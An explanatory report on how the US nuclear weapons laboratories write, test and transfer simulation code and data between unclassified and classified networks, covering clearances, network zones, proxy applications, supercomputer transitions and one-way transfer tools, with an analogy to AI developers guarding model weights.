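# Moving code and data in and out of classified computers at US nuclear weapons laboratories, and what it implies for AI developers

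## The networks, the secrets and the people on each side

Three government laboratories design and maintain US nuclear weapons: Los Alamos in New Mexico, Lawrence Livermore in California, and Sandia, whose main site is in Albuquerque, New Mexico. Much of the work is computer simulation. Programmers write a large part of the simulation software on unclassified computers, then move it to classified ones, where it runs on secret data. The classification boundary separates computers approved for classified information from those that are not. An AI developer might keep a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) on an isolated cluster, a group of AI computers with no ordinary network connection to the outside. If its engineers wrote the training code elsewhere, the developer would have a similar boundary to manage.

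The laboratories rely on simulation because they no longer carry out explosive nuclear tests. By its own count the United States conducted 1,054 of these tests between 1945 and 1992, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2020). While designers could check a calculation by exploding the device, fairly simple computation was enough. A voluntary moratorium ended testing in 1992, and it was far from clear that simulation and smaller experiments could fill the gap, according to *25 Years of Accomplishments*, the Department of Energy's history of the simulation programme it set up in the mid-1990s. Simulation results are now central to the annual reports on each weapon system, and some of those systems are more than 40 years old. The moratorium now looks less settled. President Trump suggested in October and November 2025 that testing could restart, though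 the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025) found it unclear what change of policy, if any, would follow. Resumption was still only a threat in October 2026, according to Daryl Kimball's remarks that month in the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026).

### What is secret, and who may see it

Most classified information in the United States is classified under an executive order, but nuclear weapons data falls under a statute, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which places it in a category called Restricted Data. The Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* page defines the category as all data concerning the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), or the use of that material to produce energy. Data leaves the category only when the government declassifies it or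 removes it under a particular section of the Act.

The definition of Restricted Data depends on subject matter. On its face, it covers a new number that a physicist computes about how a weapon behaves, even if no official has seen it. This is awkward for people who run simulations, because a large run produces many new numbers.

Restricted Data also has levels. Information is Secret Restricted Data if its disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause "serious damage" to national security, and Confidential Restricted Data if its disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause "damage." The *Indictment* of Wen Ho Lee, from the U.S. District Court for the District of New Mexico, gives these definitions. Lee was a Los Alamos code developer whom prosecutors charged in 1999 with moving secret files to an unclassified network. The indictment also defines weapons computing terms in unusually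 plain language for a public document.

The Energy Department issues two main clearances, L and Q. Its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* compares the background investigation for an L to the one for a Secret clearance, and the investigation for a Q to the one for Top Secret. But a person needs a Q to see Restricted Data even at the Secret level, because the department regards Restricted Data as more sensitive than other classified information. Sandia National Laboratories' *The DOE Personnel Clearance Process* explains that only US citizens can apply, and applicants and holders are subject to drug testing.

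A clearance only makes someone eligible for access. The person must also have a need-to-know, meaning that their job requires that particular information, whatever their rank or office. On a shared supercomputer, file permissions enforce this requirement. *HPC Infrastructure Security* (Martinez, Connor and colleagues, 2020), a set of Los Alamos training slides, describes giving permission only to the people working on the data. A Q-cleared physicist using a classified machine therefore still cannot access most of the data on it.

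### Four kinds of cargo

Four kinds of files cross the boundary, and the glossary from the U.S. District Court for the District of New Mexico defines the first three.

*Source code* is the set of human-readable instructions for a calculation. A weapons code has packages that model high-explosive burn, the flow of material under pressure, radiation and neutron transport, thermonuclear burn, and the ageing of the weapon.

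An *input deck* specifies the object the code will simulate. It typically contains a particular weapon's exact dimensions before detonation, its materials and their initial condition, which makes it the closest of the four kinds to a blueprint.

*Physical data libraries* describe how materials behave in general. An equation of state is a table that relates pressure and energy to temperature and density. Neutron cross sections give the likelihood that a neutron will interact with a material, and opacities give the same for radiation.

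*Output* is whatever the run produces, from a few summary numbers to images and enormous files recording the state of the whole simulated object.

Whether a file is code or a deck doesn't determine whether it is classified, because a secret can be a single constant in an otherwise harmless program. According to prosecutors, the archives listed in the indictment included one complete source code that was unclassified, a tool for comparing bomb test results with predictions. Another, which calculated the yield of a weapon's first stage, was Secret Restricted Data and contained factors that tied its answers to weapons the United States had tested. Prosecutors also listed an archive that mixed classified and unclassified tables of equations of state and opacities. In an archive of 25 files, they described 22 as unclassified and the other three as Confidential images from simulations of a first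 stage.

### The networks

Each laboratory divides its computers by the information they may hold. The main divisions line up roughly as follows.

| Laboratory | Unclassified, more open | Unclassified, more protected | Classified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Livermore | Collaboration Zone | Restricted Zone | Secure Computing Facility; iSNSI |
| Los Alamos | Turquoise | Yellow | Red |
| Sandia | Open Network | Restricted Network | Classified Network |

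The network names can be misleading. Livermore's Restricted Zone and Sandia's Restricted Network are both unclassified, and neither may hold Restricted Data. SRN stands for the unclassified Sandia Restricted Network at Sandia, but at Los Alamos it has stood for the Secure Restricted Network, another name for the classified red network.

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory keeps most of its unclassified machines in the Collaboration Zone. These machines may hold export-controlled files and most "controlled unclassified information", the government's label for material that is not secret but not for general release. The Restricted Zone may also hold two kinds of more sensitive unclassified material, one on nuclear facilities and the other on naval reactors. Users can reach most of the Collaboration Zone from the public internet, but they need a virtual private network, or an equivalent network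 at one of the other two laboratories, to reach the Restricted Zone. The laboratory's *Accessing the Collaboration and Restricted Zones* forbids logging in to a Restricted Zone machine from a Collaboration Zone machine.

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory split its unclassified side this way largely to give more people access. The lab's *Bulletin 468*, which announced the change, attributed it to new collaborations and opened the Collaboration Zone to foreign nationals, including those from countries the government considers sensitive. Work on files that needed extra controls went to the Restricted Zone.

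Livermore's classified computing is split between the Secure Computing Facility and a separate network called iSNSI. The laboratory describes the Secure Computing Facility as physically isolated from its unclassified machines. The facility may hold information up to Secret Restricted Data, and its computers include El Capitan, one of the laboratory's top-ranked supercomputers. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *New Account Setup*, requesting an account at the facility requires a Q clearance. iSNSI carries secret national security information, which is ordinary classified material that falls outside the Atomic Energy Act, and has its own supercomputer, Pinot.

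Los Alamos names its networks by colour. *High-Performance Computing at Los Alamos* (Mohd-Yusof, 2011) described yellow as the default network for unclassified computers, behind a firewall, and turquoise as the network for work with outside partners, who log in from the internet through a gateway. Turquoise had its own file system, and at that time no export-controlled code or data could go on it. The red network was "physically disconnected from any other network". It had most of the computing power, about 2.5 petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second), compared with 0.31 on the unclassified machines. By October 2025, turquoise included a "Restricted Enclave", which users of Livermore's Restricted Zone could enter directly, according to connection instructions from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory.

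The Restricted Network, Sandia's middle network, is its most widely used. In *Network Operations at Sandia National Laboratories*, Rarick (2007) counted more than 26,000 machines on the Restricted Network, 2,900 on the Open Network and 3,800 on the Classified Network, plus about 1,100 standalone classified computers. Staff away from the site can reach the Restricted Network through a gateway, but the off-site instructions from Sandia National Laboratories list the Classified Network as "Not Available".

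Lawrence Livermore and Sandia National Laboratories both try to make the two sides of the boundary alike. Livermore replicates many of its computing resources across zones to give users a consistent experience, according to its *Access Prerequisites*. Sandia's cluster list includes what look like twin machines, Amber on the Restricted Network and Stout on the Classified Network. Each has 1,496 nodes and a speed of 10 petaflops, with the same processor model and the same memory. Red Storm, a Sandia supercomputer of the mid-2000s, connected to one unclassified network and one classified network, and *Red Storm Infrastructure* gives the general rule that any service on the unclassified network would also appear on the classified one. This helps programmers a lot, because code that compiles and runs outside has a good chance of doing so inside.

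### Isolated from what?

Classified computers at the three laboratories are connected to one another, although the phrase "physically disconnected from any other network" can suggest that each sits alone in a locked room. A user logged in to a classified machine at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory can connect directly to Crossroads, a classified supercomputer at Los Alamos, without typing another password, if they have an account there and a valid electronic credential. Livermore also lists tools for copying files over a classified network between the file systems and archives of all three laboratories. Staff at each laboratory can apply for accounts on the others' machines.

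The laboratories exchange large amounts of data. Martinez and colleagues work through a real case in which a user runs a code at another laboratory and wants more than 100 terabytes of sensitive results back at Los Alamos within days. The transfer requires a dedicated fibre line with no competing traffic, an encryptor at each end, and infrastructure that costs over a million dollars a year.

So the classified computers are isolated from networks of lower classification. A file can travel from California to New Mexico without crossing the classification boundary, while a copy between two computers in the same building may cross it. This arrangement spares the laboratories many crossings, because a result needed at another site can be sent there without leaving the classified side. But it also means that harmful software that got into the classified side at one laboratory would have working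 connections to two more, although accounts, permissions and need-to-know rules would still hinder it.

### The people

Often the same person works on both the unclassified and classified sides. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's guide to its file transfer service, users must already have an account on at least one unclassified machine and one classified machine. The user logs in on one side to drop a file off and logs in again on the other to collect it. For people who cannot reach the classified network from their own offices, the laboratory provides shared offices with separate workstations for the two networks.

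The unclassified side also has many users who never use the classified side. Foreign nationals cannot hold a clearance, but they can work in the Collaboration Zone, as can researchers at nine partner universities, including Stanford and MIT. A laboratory that did all its programming on the classified side would lose these people or have to wait for the eligible ones to pass a background investigation.

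A cleared programmer working on an unclassified computer knows secrets and could type one into a comment or a test case. No network design can prevent this, so the laboratories depend on training and the programmer's judgement as well as on separate networks.

### Why the two directions differ

Moving a file from an unclassified network to a classified one (an inward transfer) can bring in harmful software, while moving a file the other way (an outward transfer) can let secrets out. The laboratories have built their rules mainly around the second danger. The Livermore guide attributes the difference to an "asymmetric need". Somebody has to confirm that a file leaving the classified side holds nothing classified, but a file going in doesn't need that check. Under the guide, any user can get permission to send files in and is responsible for guarding against viruses and other hazards. Permission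 to send files out covers specified kinds of file and requires approval from a division leader or department head, and a trained reviewer then inspects what the user wants to send. Los Alamos already treated the two directions differently in the early 1990s, when it kept classified and unclassified files in one shared storage system. Users on the secure side could open unclassified files freely, but users on the unclassified side were forbidden to open classified files.

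There is a decent argument for controlling what leaves a classified network more strictly than what enters it. A secret that reaches an unclassified network may be copied within minutes, and nobody can retrieve the copies. A malicious program that reaches a classified network can collect secrets, but it has no internet connection over which to send them. The secrets can get out only if a person carries them or the program hides them in a file that passes review. Strict control over what leaves therefore limits the harm that lax control over what enters can do.

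That holds for theft but not for sabotage. A program that quietly made a weapons code give wrong answers would do all its damage inside the classified network, and the reviewers of outgoing files, who look for secrets, would have no particular reason to notice. Martinez and colleagues list the scientific accuracy of data alongside need-to-know among the things that security has to protect, and they point out that months of runs can be costly to reproduce. Outgoing review does little to protect that accuracy, so the laboratories have to rely on whatever checks happen before a program arrives and after it starts to run.

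## Which parts of a weapons simulation can be written and tested outside

How much of a weapons simulation the laboratories can write outside depends on how they structure the program. Weapons programmers call the largest programs integrated codes because each one combines models of several kinds of physics. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that manages the weapons programme, pays for these codes. NNSA's *Advanced Simulation and Computing National Code Strategy* (2009) set out a plan to consolidate about 14 of them into seven capabilities. Two of the seven were to model nuclear performance, so that scientists could check one against the other.

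### General parts and weapon parts

An integrated code rests on a stack of more general software. The bottom layer consists of libraries for tasks common to all large simulations, such as dividing an object into small cells, solving big systems of equations, and spreading the work over thousands of processors. The physics packages above them calculate, for example, how a shock moves through metal. Models specific to weapons sit on top. Users supply input decks and data from old nuclear tests when they run the code. Generally, the lower a piece sits in this stack, the less it reveals about weapons and the easier it is to write outside.

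Much of the basic software underneath a weapons simulation is public. MARBL, one of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's newer codes, came out of a project to simulate experiments driven by high explosives, magnetic fields or lasers, according to the Exascale Computing Project, an Energy Department effort to prepare software for the fastest supercomputers. The MARBL project supports the maintenance of the weapons stockpile. Yet many of MARBL's shared components come from Axom, an open-source library that Livermore first wrote for MARBL and now uses in several other codes. MARBL also relies heavily on two other open-source libraries, MFEM and RAJA. MFEM solves equations by the finite element method, which breaks an object into small pieces and approximates the physics on each. RAJA lets a programmer write a calculation once and run it on different kinds of processor. Lawrence Livermore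 National Laboratory (2024) credited both with helping the MARBL team add physics needed for fusion modelling.

A software library can be public and still have come from weapons work, as MFEM did. According to a timeline in Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *MFEM*, the library started as support for a research project on new ways to simulate moving materials. The laboratory released it as open source, and the research led to a new code in the laboratory's weapons directorate.

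Working in the open also lets more people contribute. In 2020, when much of MARBL's development and testing took place, the project hosted five summer students remotely and funded three doctoral projects, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. That would have been very hard to arrange for a code that existed only on classified machines.

ARES, another Livermore code, depends on 46 libraries. S&TR's *Expediting Research with Spack* (2023), an article in the laboratory's research magazine, sorts them into physics, utility, mathematics and external packages. Programmers build them with Spack, an open-source tool that finds compatible package versions and installs them. A single mismatch can stop the build. Livermore and a group of trusted contributors maintain the roughly 100,000 lines at Spack's core, but most of the other 250,000 lines, which tell Spack how to build particular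 packages, come from outside the laboratory. More than 1,200 people have contributed, and about 40 can approve changes. This saves Livermore a great deal of work, but it also means the laboratory relies on build instructions from many people it does not employ.

Sandia's codes also use general parts for a military purpose. Its RAMSES suite predicts whether weapon systems will survive hostile radiation and lightning strikes, but the modules listed in Sandia National Laboratories' *Integrated Codes* include an electrical simulator, a simulator of electronic devices, and programs that track electrons and photons through matter. Many engineering firms could have programs that fit these descriptions.

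### Where "code is open, data is secret" fails

At the bottom of the stack, it is roughly true that the code is open and the data is secret, but higher up this is wrong in several ways.

Data can get into code through calibration. Where scientists can't yet calculate a physical process well, they often use an adjustable number instead and set it so that the simulation gives good answers. NNSA notes that people call these gaps "knobs". If scientists set a knob to match nuclear test results, its value contains information about the devices tested. The secret first-stage yield code in the Lee indictment contained such factors. A programmer can sometimes move these numbers into a separate file that the code reads when it runs, so the code itself doesn't contain them. That won't work if the secret is the form of an equation or the fact that designers had to include a particular effect.

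Whole codes can be secret too. The best official evidence is the Department of Energy's *Control of Nuclear Weapon Data* (2026), an August order that abolishes a label called Sigma 18. The label put an extra need-to-know restriction on information that would greatly help another country to build a proven American design. It covered complete designs and "weapon design codes", including one-dimensional codes that combine hydrodynamics (the motion of materials under force) and radiation transport with fission or fusion burn, and codes with two- and three-dimensional capabilities. Under the department's previous order, *Control of Nuclear Weapon Data* (2011), anything in Sigma 18 was Secret or Top Secret Restricted Data. Abolishing the label did not declassify that information.

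You can't tell from a list of the physics in a code whether it must stay on classified computers. Anyone can download a Livermore program that models hydrodynamics in three dimensions. HYDRA, which scientists used to design the December 2022 laser experiment that achieved fusion ignition, models hydrodynamics, radiation transfer and the products of burn. That is close to the department's description of a one-dimensional weapon design code. But *Supporting Hydra at SNL* (Lawson, Beckwith and Heer, 2022), an account of bringing the code to Sandia, shows that Livermore keeps at least the instructions for building HYDRA in its unclassified Restricted Zone. In the department's description, the words "weapon design" must matter more than the list of physics. Presumably the decision depends on how much a code's models and settings reveal about real weapons.

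A program's function also doesn't determine whether it is classified. *Nuclear Weapons Restricted Data Downloaded by Dr. Lee onto Portable Tapes*, a Federation of American Scientists chart based on a statement by the US attorney general and the FBI director, includes source codes for comparing bomb test results with predictions, though the indictment had listed one such program as unclassified.

An unclassified code is not necessarily public. *El Capitan Readiness L2 Summary* (LeGendre and Bertsch, 2025) lists ARES, MARBL and Miranda among the major unclassified codes of the NNSA simulation programme. But S&TR describes ARES and HYDRA as proprietary, so outsiders cannot freely obtain their source code.

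Export law adds a further restriction, which Sandia handles by making separate versions of a code. Sierra/SolidMechanics, a Sandia program unrelated to Livermore's supercomputer Sierra, has a standard version and some alternate versions with extra capabilities. These capabilities include models for materials that deform very far and very fast, in which pressure depends on energy, and tools for simulating blasts. They fall under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the State Department's export rules for military technology, and Sandia gives the alternate versions only to organisations that comply with those rules. Sandia National Laboratories' *Sierra/SolidMechanics 5.20 ITAR Users' Guide* (2024) describes only the additions and refers readers to the standard guide for everything else.

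The same design would suit the classification boundary. Programmers could write the general code outside and add the classified models to it inside. The general code would need fixed places where a model can plug in. A change that looks harmless to the outside programmers may also break a classified model that they can't see.

The public record does not show the classification status of some well-known codes. NNSA's *Quarterly Highlights* (2025) describes how Los Alamos used its xRAGE code to predict the neutron images that instruments record during laser fusion experiments. That use of the code is publishable, but any given version of the source code could still be unclassified, export-controlled or secret.

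Combining information can also make it more sensitive. The Department of Energy's 2011 order defined a complete design as a compilation of materials, masses, dimensions, contours and specifications detailed enough for someone to copy the weapon. The compilation got the Sigma 18 label, but once separated, each document lost the label and returned to its original classification. Those documents could already be classified, so the rule does not show that unclassified pieces can become classified when combined. But that can happen too, because Restricted Data depends on subject matter. A list of materials may be harmless, and so may a set of dimensions, but a file that matches one to the other describes a weapon part.

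For a programmer, the risk of combination comes from ordinary conveniences such as default settings, worked examples and test suites. Suppose a code offers 200 material models, all unclassified, and its tests always run the same five together. A reader might learn a lot from that choice. A scan for secret words or numbers would not find the problem, because recognizing it requires a person who knows what the five have in common.

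### Testing without the real problem

Developers who write a code outside the classified computers can't run it there on the problems it was written to solve, so they test it on others. Some of these are full-sized problems in unclassified physics. On El Capitan, the ARES team used 97.5 billion cells to simulate a Rayleigh–Taylor instability in a converging geometry. This instability occurs when a light fluid pushes on a heavy one and the boundary between them breaks into fingers. The MARBL team simulated the ripples that form where two layers of material slide past each other, and the Miranda team simulated a wind tunnel. All three simulations appear in LeGendre and Bertsch's report on the machine's readiness.

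The laboratories also write proxy applications, which are small unclassified programs that imitate the computing behaviour of a restricted or unwieldy one. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Livermore Unstructured Lagrangian Explicit Shock Hydrodynamics* describes LULESH, one of the best known, as typical of hydrodynamics codes such as ALE3D, a much larger Livermore program. According to the laboratory's *Hydrodynamics challenge problem*, LULESH began as one of five challenge problems for a Pentagon research programme, and its original reference code came from a production code at Livermore.

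LULESH solves a single problem, the Sedov blast wave. A large amount of energy appears at one point in a uniform gas, and a shock spreads outward from it. The problem has an exact answer. If the energy is E and the original density of the gas is ρ, then after time t the shock has reached a radius of

R = k (E t² / ρ)^(1/5)

where k is a constant that depends on the gas. A programmer who has moved LULESH to a new kind of processor can compare its answer with the exact one and see at once whether the move broke anything. The problem also scales to any size, so the same test can run on a laptop or a supercomputer.

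LULESH keeps the numerical methods, programming style and data movement of a large code. For example, the cells of its mesh form a regular grid in the standard test, so the program could work out each cell's neighbours by arithmetic. It looks them up in a list instead, as a real code must when it models a complicated shape. The lookups slow the program down, but the laboratory asks people who modify LULESH to keep them, because a version without them couldn't be used to predict the real code's performance.

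LULESH leaves out nearly everything else. The problem is written into the program, so there is no input deck to protect. The only material is an ideal gas. Version 2.0 divided the gas into regions, as if there were several materials, but Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *LULESH* repository explains that every region holds the same gas. The regions are there to make LULESH access scattered parts of memory, as a code does when it handles materials one at a time. The program is about 5,250 lines long, according to the laboratory. Some of the laboratory's real applications have millions of lines, written over 40 years.

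A small public program is useful partly because anyone can rewrite it. Programmers have written versions of LULESH in more than a dozen languages and programming systems, including several for graphics processors. Trying all of those on a code with millions of lines would take years, and most of those programmers could not have had access to such a code.

Proxies also help the laboratories buy computers. A company designing a new machine can't test it with a secret code, but it can run a proxy in its own offices. In a talk, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2017) said that proxies had been key drivers of the work with vendors and warned that computing centres use them to choose their next machine. LULESH was in the test suite for one such purchase. When Livermore accepted El Capitan in 2024, the benchmarks included Kripke and Quicksilver, which imitate two ways of calculating how particles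 travel, and PENNANT and Laghos, which imitate hydrodynamics.

The same talk compared a proxy to a scale model, which has the wrong weight but can still show the aerodynamics of the real thing. The comparison holds only for the part of the code that the proxy copies. LULESH doesn't simulate radiation, yet NNSA reports that one method of simulating heat radiation often takes the most computation in large fusion and high-energy-density simulations. A machine chosen only for its speed on LULESH might therefore run the real code more slowly than expected. Choosing well takes a set of proxies, and people who know the real code need to help write them. They also need to keep updating the proxies as the real code changes, which Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory gave as a reason for producing version 2.0 of LULESH.

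### Machines that start outside

The laboratories use their largest classified supercomputers for unclassified work first. Sequoia, an IBM machine at Livermore, arrived in early 2012 and ran unclassified problems for about a year. Los Alamos researchers simulated turbulence on it, Sandia researchers studied the metal tantalum, and a Livermore team used all 1,572,864 of its processor cores to simulate lasers striking plasma. Another project modelled the electrical signals in a human heart. NNSA announced in April 2013 that Sequoia had completed its move to classified work. According to the announcement, carried by R&D World as *NNSA Sequoia Supercomputer Transitions to Classified Work* (2013), the unclassified period let NNSA researchers and IBM's computer scientists work out the bugs.

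El Capitan followed the same course. Its compute nodes (the individual computers within it) arrived between March and May 2024. Administrators got access in June, and the first users then reached it through the Collaboration Zone. The laboratory formally accepted the machine in October. Before it could move to the classified side, the team had to demonstrate at least three unclassified codes from the weapons simulation programme on it. The ARES, MARBL and Miranda runs met that requirement. ARES processed its problem four times as fast on 2,048 El Capitan nodes as it had on 4,096 nodes of Sierra, the previous flagship.

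LeGendre and Bertsch's count of the jobs run before the move ends on 16 March 2025, and NNSA puts the move at the end of that month, so the changeover seems to have taken about two weeks. By August, designers had used El Capitan for three-dimensional simulations to support the annual stockpile assessment.

Running the machine outside first makes sense because the manufacturer's engineers can examine any failure while nothing on it is secret. Once it moves inside, its storage holds Restricted Data, and bringing it back out would be far harder than taking it in. The move is also an unusual inward transfer, because it brings in a complete computer, with all its firmware, that outside collaborators may have been using for months.

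Once the large computer moves to classified use, programmers outside still need a similar one, so the laboratory buys a smaller sister machine of the same type. R&D World gives the speeds of Sequoia and its sister, and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory gives those of the later pairs.

| Classified machine | Speed (petaflops) | Unclassified sister | Speed (petaflops) | Sister's speed as a share |
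|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequoia | 20 | Vulcan | 5 | 25% |
| Sierra | 125 | Lassen | 23 | 18% |
| El Capitan | 2,790 | Tuolumne | 288 | 10% |

The heart project moved from Sequoia to Vulcan. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory says Tuolumne has the same architecture as El Capitan and is faster than Sierra. RZAdams, an even smaller related system, runs at 32 petaflops and, judging by its name, serves the Restricted Zone.

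The outside machines have become very powerful, but each is a smaller fraction of its classified counterpart than the one before. Tuolumne has 1,152 nodes, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's specifications. The ARES and MARBL demonstrations on El Capitan used 2,048 nodes each, and Miranda used 4,096. Tuolumne is too small to repeat those runs, so a fault that shows up only on 2,000 nodes will now show up only on the classified machine.

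*U on Up*, a Los Alamos poster (Rosenberger 2022), makes a similar case for cloud computing. If rented computers work the same way at every classification level, staff can learn on unclassified ones, then apply what they learned and reuse their code on classified ones.

### When a fault appears only inside

A code that passes every test outside may still fail inside. The secret input deck may put the code in conditions no public test reached. The run may be larger than any outside machine can manage. The code may also run on slightly different software inside.

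This last cause is easy to underestimate. Sandia has 31 code teams, with more than 200 developers, working across all three of its network levels. *Advanced Simulation and Computing DevOps Unified Environment at Sandia National Laboratories* (Strack and Warnock, 2023) describes an attempt to give them all a common set of tools. The set had 34 products: 13 outside libraries, nine development tools, five compilers, five programs for finding faults and measuring speed, and two versions of the software that passes messages between processors. Some teams used build systems from before 1995, and Sandia had already tried several times to unify them. One solver library had 326 configuration options, and no two of the code teams compared had chosen the same configuration. With so many combinations, on several kinds of machine and three networks, small differences between the outside and the inside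 are inevitable.

Suppose a code crashes on a classified machine and the programmer suspects the compiler, the program that turns source code into instructions for the processor. The manufacturer may be the only one who can fix the compiler, but its engineers can't look at the failing run without a Q clearance and a need-to-know. The programmer's best course is to build a small unclassified example that fails in the same way. They would remove the physics unrelated to the crash, replace the weapon with a plain shape and an ordinary material, and check whether the fault remains. If it does, they can run the example on an unclassified machine such as Tuolumne and show it to anyone.

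This works well for a compiler that crashes on a particular loop, but badly when the fault depends on the details the programmer has to remove. If a solver fails only for a certain arrangement of layers, an example that still fails may reveal something about that arrangement. A programmer who writes the example from memory on an unclassified computer judges alone whether it does, unless they ask a derivative classifier, a person trained to decide from official guides what is classified. The hardest case is probably a code that finishes normally but gives a slightly wrong answer, because the only evidence of the error may be a classified test result.

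The laboratories have published little about how they handle this. Auten and Epperly note in *The Road to El Capitan*, a Livermore booklet, that staff must manage compiler bugs carefully on classified systems, especially when hardware vendors help to fix them. "Large-scale codes often break compilers," says John Gyllenhaal, who leads Livermore's compiler team for its most advanced machines.

One defence is to find the faults early. Livermore installed small versions of El Capitan from 2021. Programmers from the three laboratories met engineers from the manufacturers, Hewlett Packard Enterprise and AMD, at Livermore and Sandia for several days at a time. Between meetings, a joint group passed bug reports to the two companies, which responded with software updates. Gyllenhaal expected that any code that compiled on the early machines would compile on El Capitan.

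As another defence, Livermore has traditionally kept at least two compilers on each type of machine, so that a team waiting for a repair to one can switch to the other. The team can do this inside, without explaining the fault to anybody. The laboratory likes to have two versions of the message-passing software for the same reason. Gyllenhaal says switching compilers works less well than it used to, because most compilers now share the same open-source base and so can share its bugs.

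Sandia staff prepared the supporting software for HYDRA's move to Sandia without access to HYDRA's source code. The HYDRA team had found that the message-passing package Sandia supported on all its clusters introduced bugs when the code ran, so the staff built another and checked it with miniAMR, a small benchmark. To test the rest of the software stack, they picked two open libraries to represent HYDRA's needs, MFEM and the equation solver Hypre, and ran a public test suite on both. Lawson and colleagues also used the tests to identify features that might fail without affecting the finished code.

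These tests could show that the libraries worked at Sandia, but not that HYDRA would. For example, the message-passing package was in general use on Sandia's machines, yet people found the bugs in it when they ran HYDRA.

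## Moving code and data in

After a code passes its tests outside the classified system, the programmer moves it onto the classified machine. At Livermore the transfer usually takes 10 to 15 minutes, and no reviewer reads the file during that time.

### One file's route through Livermore

A programmer who has repaired an unclassified code and wants to run the new version on El Capitan needs an account on Livermore's File Interchange Service, which the computer coordinator for their part of the laboratory must approve. The *Quick Start Guide* from Livermore Computing, the laboratory's computing centre, lists the other requirements: approved plans for classified access, and a PIN and an electronic token that work on each network. The user types an eight-character PIN followed by a six-digit code from the token, and the PIN should be different on the classified side. Approval to send files in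 covers the person rather than each file and doesn't expire, so the programmer does the paperwork only once.

The service has four servers, one in each of the two unclassified zones and one on each of the two classified networks. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory gives each user a private space on the servers, with a TO directory for outgoing files and a FROM directory for incoming files. The programmer logs in to the server in their own zone and copies the file into TO. Within five minutes the service queues it in a batch with other people's files. The batch then crosses a one-way link, and the server on the classified side puts the file in the programmer's FROM directory.

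A big file takes longer than the usual 10 to 15 minutes, and so does a small file behind a big one, because the batches cross in order. The sender gets no message when the file arrives, so they have to log in on the classified side and look in FROM, then look again a few minutes later if it is empty. In an earlier bulletin, Livermore Computing told users to phone its hotline if a file had not appeared after 15 minutes. The service deletes files left in FROM for more than several days.

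The delay is short, but it slows debugging because it recurs with every change. A programmer can edit the code outside, send it in, build it and read the error message about four times an hour at best.

The service also changes file names. It keeps letters, digits and any dots inside a name, but replaces every other character with an underscore, including hyphens, spaces and a dot at the start. A file named ".gitignore" would arrive as "_gitignore", and a program looking for the original name wouldn't find it. The service doesn't accept directories either. Programmers get around both limits by packing everything into one archive file and unpacking it after it arrives. This also keeps the parts of a program together, since files within a batch can cross in any order.

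Livermore's servers refuse connections from off-site computers, even through a virtual private network. But someone working from home can log in to a computer at the laboratory and connect from there. The ban therefore limits which machines can send files over the link more than it limits where people can work.

For very large one-time transfers, Livermore still offers tape. Operators watch a collection area, write the waiting files to a tape and carry it to the classified server, generally within four hours. The tape service has a capacity of 3 terabytes, compared with 1 terabyte for the link, and neither separately limits the size of a single file.

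Besides capacity, tape has the advantage that the user gets an email on the unclassified side confirming that the files have arrived. That email carries a little information out of the classified side, presumably because the operators walk back to the unclassified side and can report the delivery. The link cannot send even that confirmation back.

### When two people had to watch

In the early 2000s the service ran entirely on tape. Two computers, named reebok and nike, stood on either side of the boundary, and operators carried tapes between them. According to Livermore Computing's *File Interchange Service (FIS) Manual*, the operators decided when to write a tape based on how many files were waiting and for how long. Files rarely waited more than two hours, and most transfers finished within an hour.

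File size limits were a bigger nuisance than transfer speed. Livermore expanded the disks on each side to 36 gigabytes in August 2002, but the limit for a single file was still just under 2 gigabytes. This was awkward for programmers who had packed a large code into one archive to protect its file names.

By then, Energy Department and Livermore security rules required two people to perform and witness every inward transfer. Two operators did this during the week. On weekends and holidays there was usually only one operator, so routine transfers stopped. A user who was on site and couldn't wait could call the operations office, walk over to the building and serve as the second person.

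The rule requiring a second person may have served mainly to stop secrets from leaving, although it applied to files going in. Two operators watching a tape drive could not have told whether a program on the tape was malicious, but they could see whether a colleague used the wrong tape or carried back one that had been in a classified machine. If the rule was meant to stop secrets from leaving, a one-way link does the job better, because no one handles a tape and so no one needs to be watched.

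Livermore Computing later made the link the default for inward transfers and discouraged tape transfers, which ran only during working hours. At that stage the link accepted files of up to 10 gigabytes, and users were to send no more than 20 gigabytes at a time. Livermore Computing also added a link into iSNSI, the other classified network. Tape remained the only way to move data out of either classified network.

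| | Tape, early 2000s | Tape, current | One-way link, current |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who moves the file | Two operators | Operators | Nobody |
| Usual time | Under an hour | Within 4 hours | 10 to 15 minutes |
| Size limit | Just under 2 GB per file | 3 TB in total | 1 TB in total |
| How the sender learns of arrival | Looks inside | Email | Looks inside |

Tape now takes longer than it did 20 years ago, perhaps because few inward files still go that way.

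### Copying a repository on every push

Livermore's service moves whatever file a person puts in a directory. That suits occasional transfers, but a code team may change its program several times a day, and someone has to remember to send each version. The 2020 poster *GitLab Autodiode Project* describes how programmers at Sandia National Laboratories automated this step with a tool that copies a whole code repository to a more highly classified network each time somebody changes it.

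Autodiode works with GitLab, a program that stores a project's code and the history of its changes. When a programmer sends new changes to the outside GitLab repository, which is called a push, this alerts a program called the Sender. The Sender downloads the project and packs it into an archive with a manifest that specifies where the copy should go. The archive then crosses the one-way link. On the other side, a program called the Receiver finds the archive, reads the manifest and replaces the project on the inner GitLab server with the new version. One push can send the project to several networks.

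The inner copy is a mirror, which people can read but not change. To add something classified, a team creates a separate project on the inside, using the mirror as its base. In the poster's example, the unclassified project is called MyApp-base and the classified one MyApp-extension.

The mirror has to be read-only so that the base can be changed only on the outside. The inner copy can then be out of date, but it can't contain changes that the outside copy lacks. If the mirror were writable, a programmer on the classified side could fix a bug in the inner copy while the outside copy still had it. The next push from outside would either overwrite the fix or leave somebody to merge the two versions by hand. After a year of small fixes there would be two different programs, and the team would have to work out which one its tests applied to.

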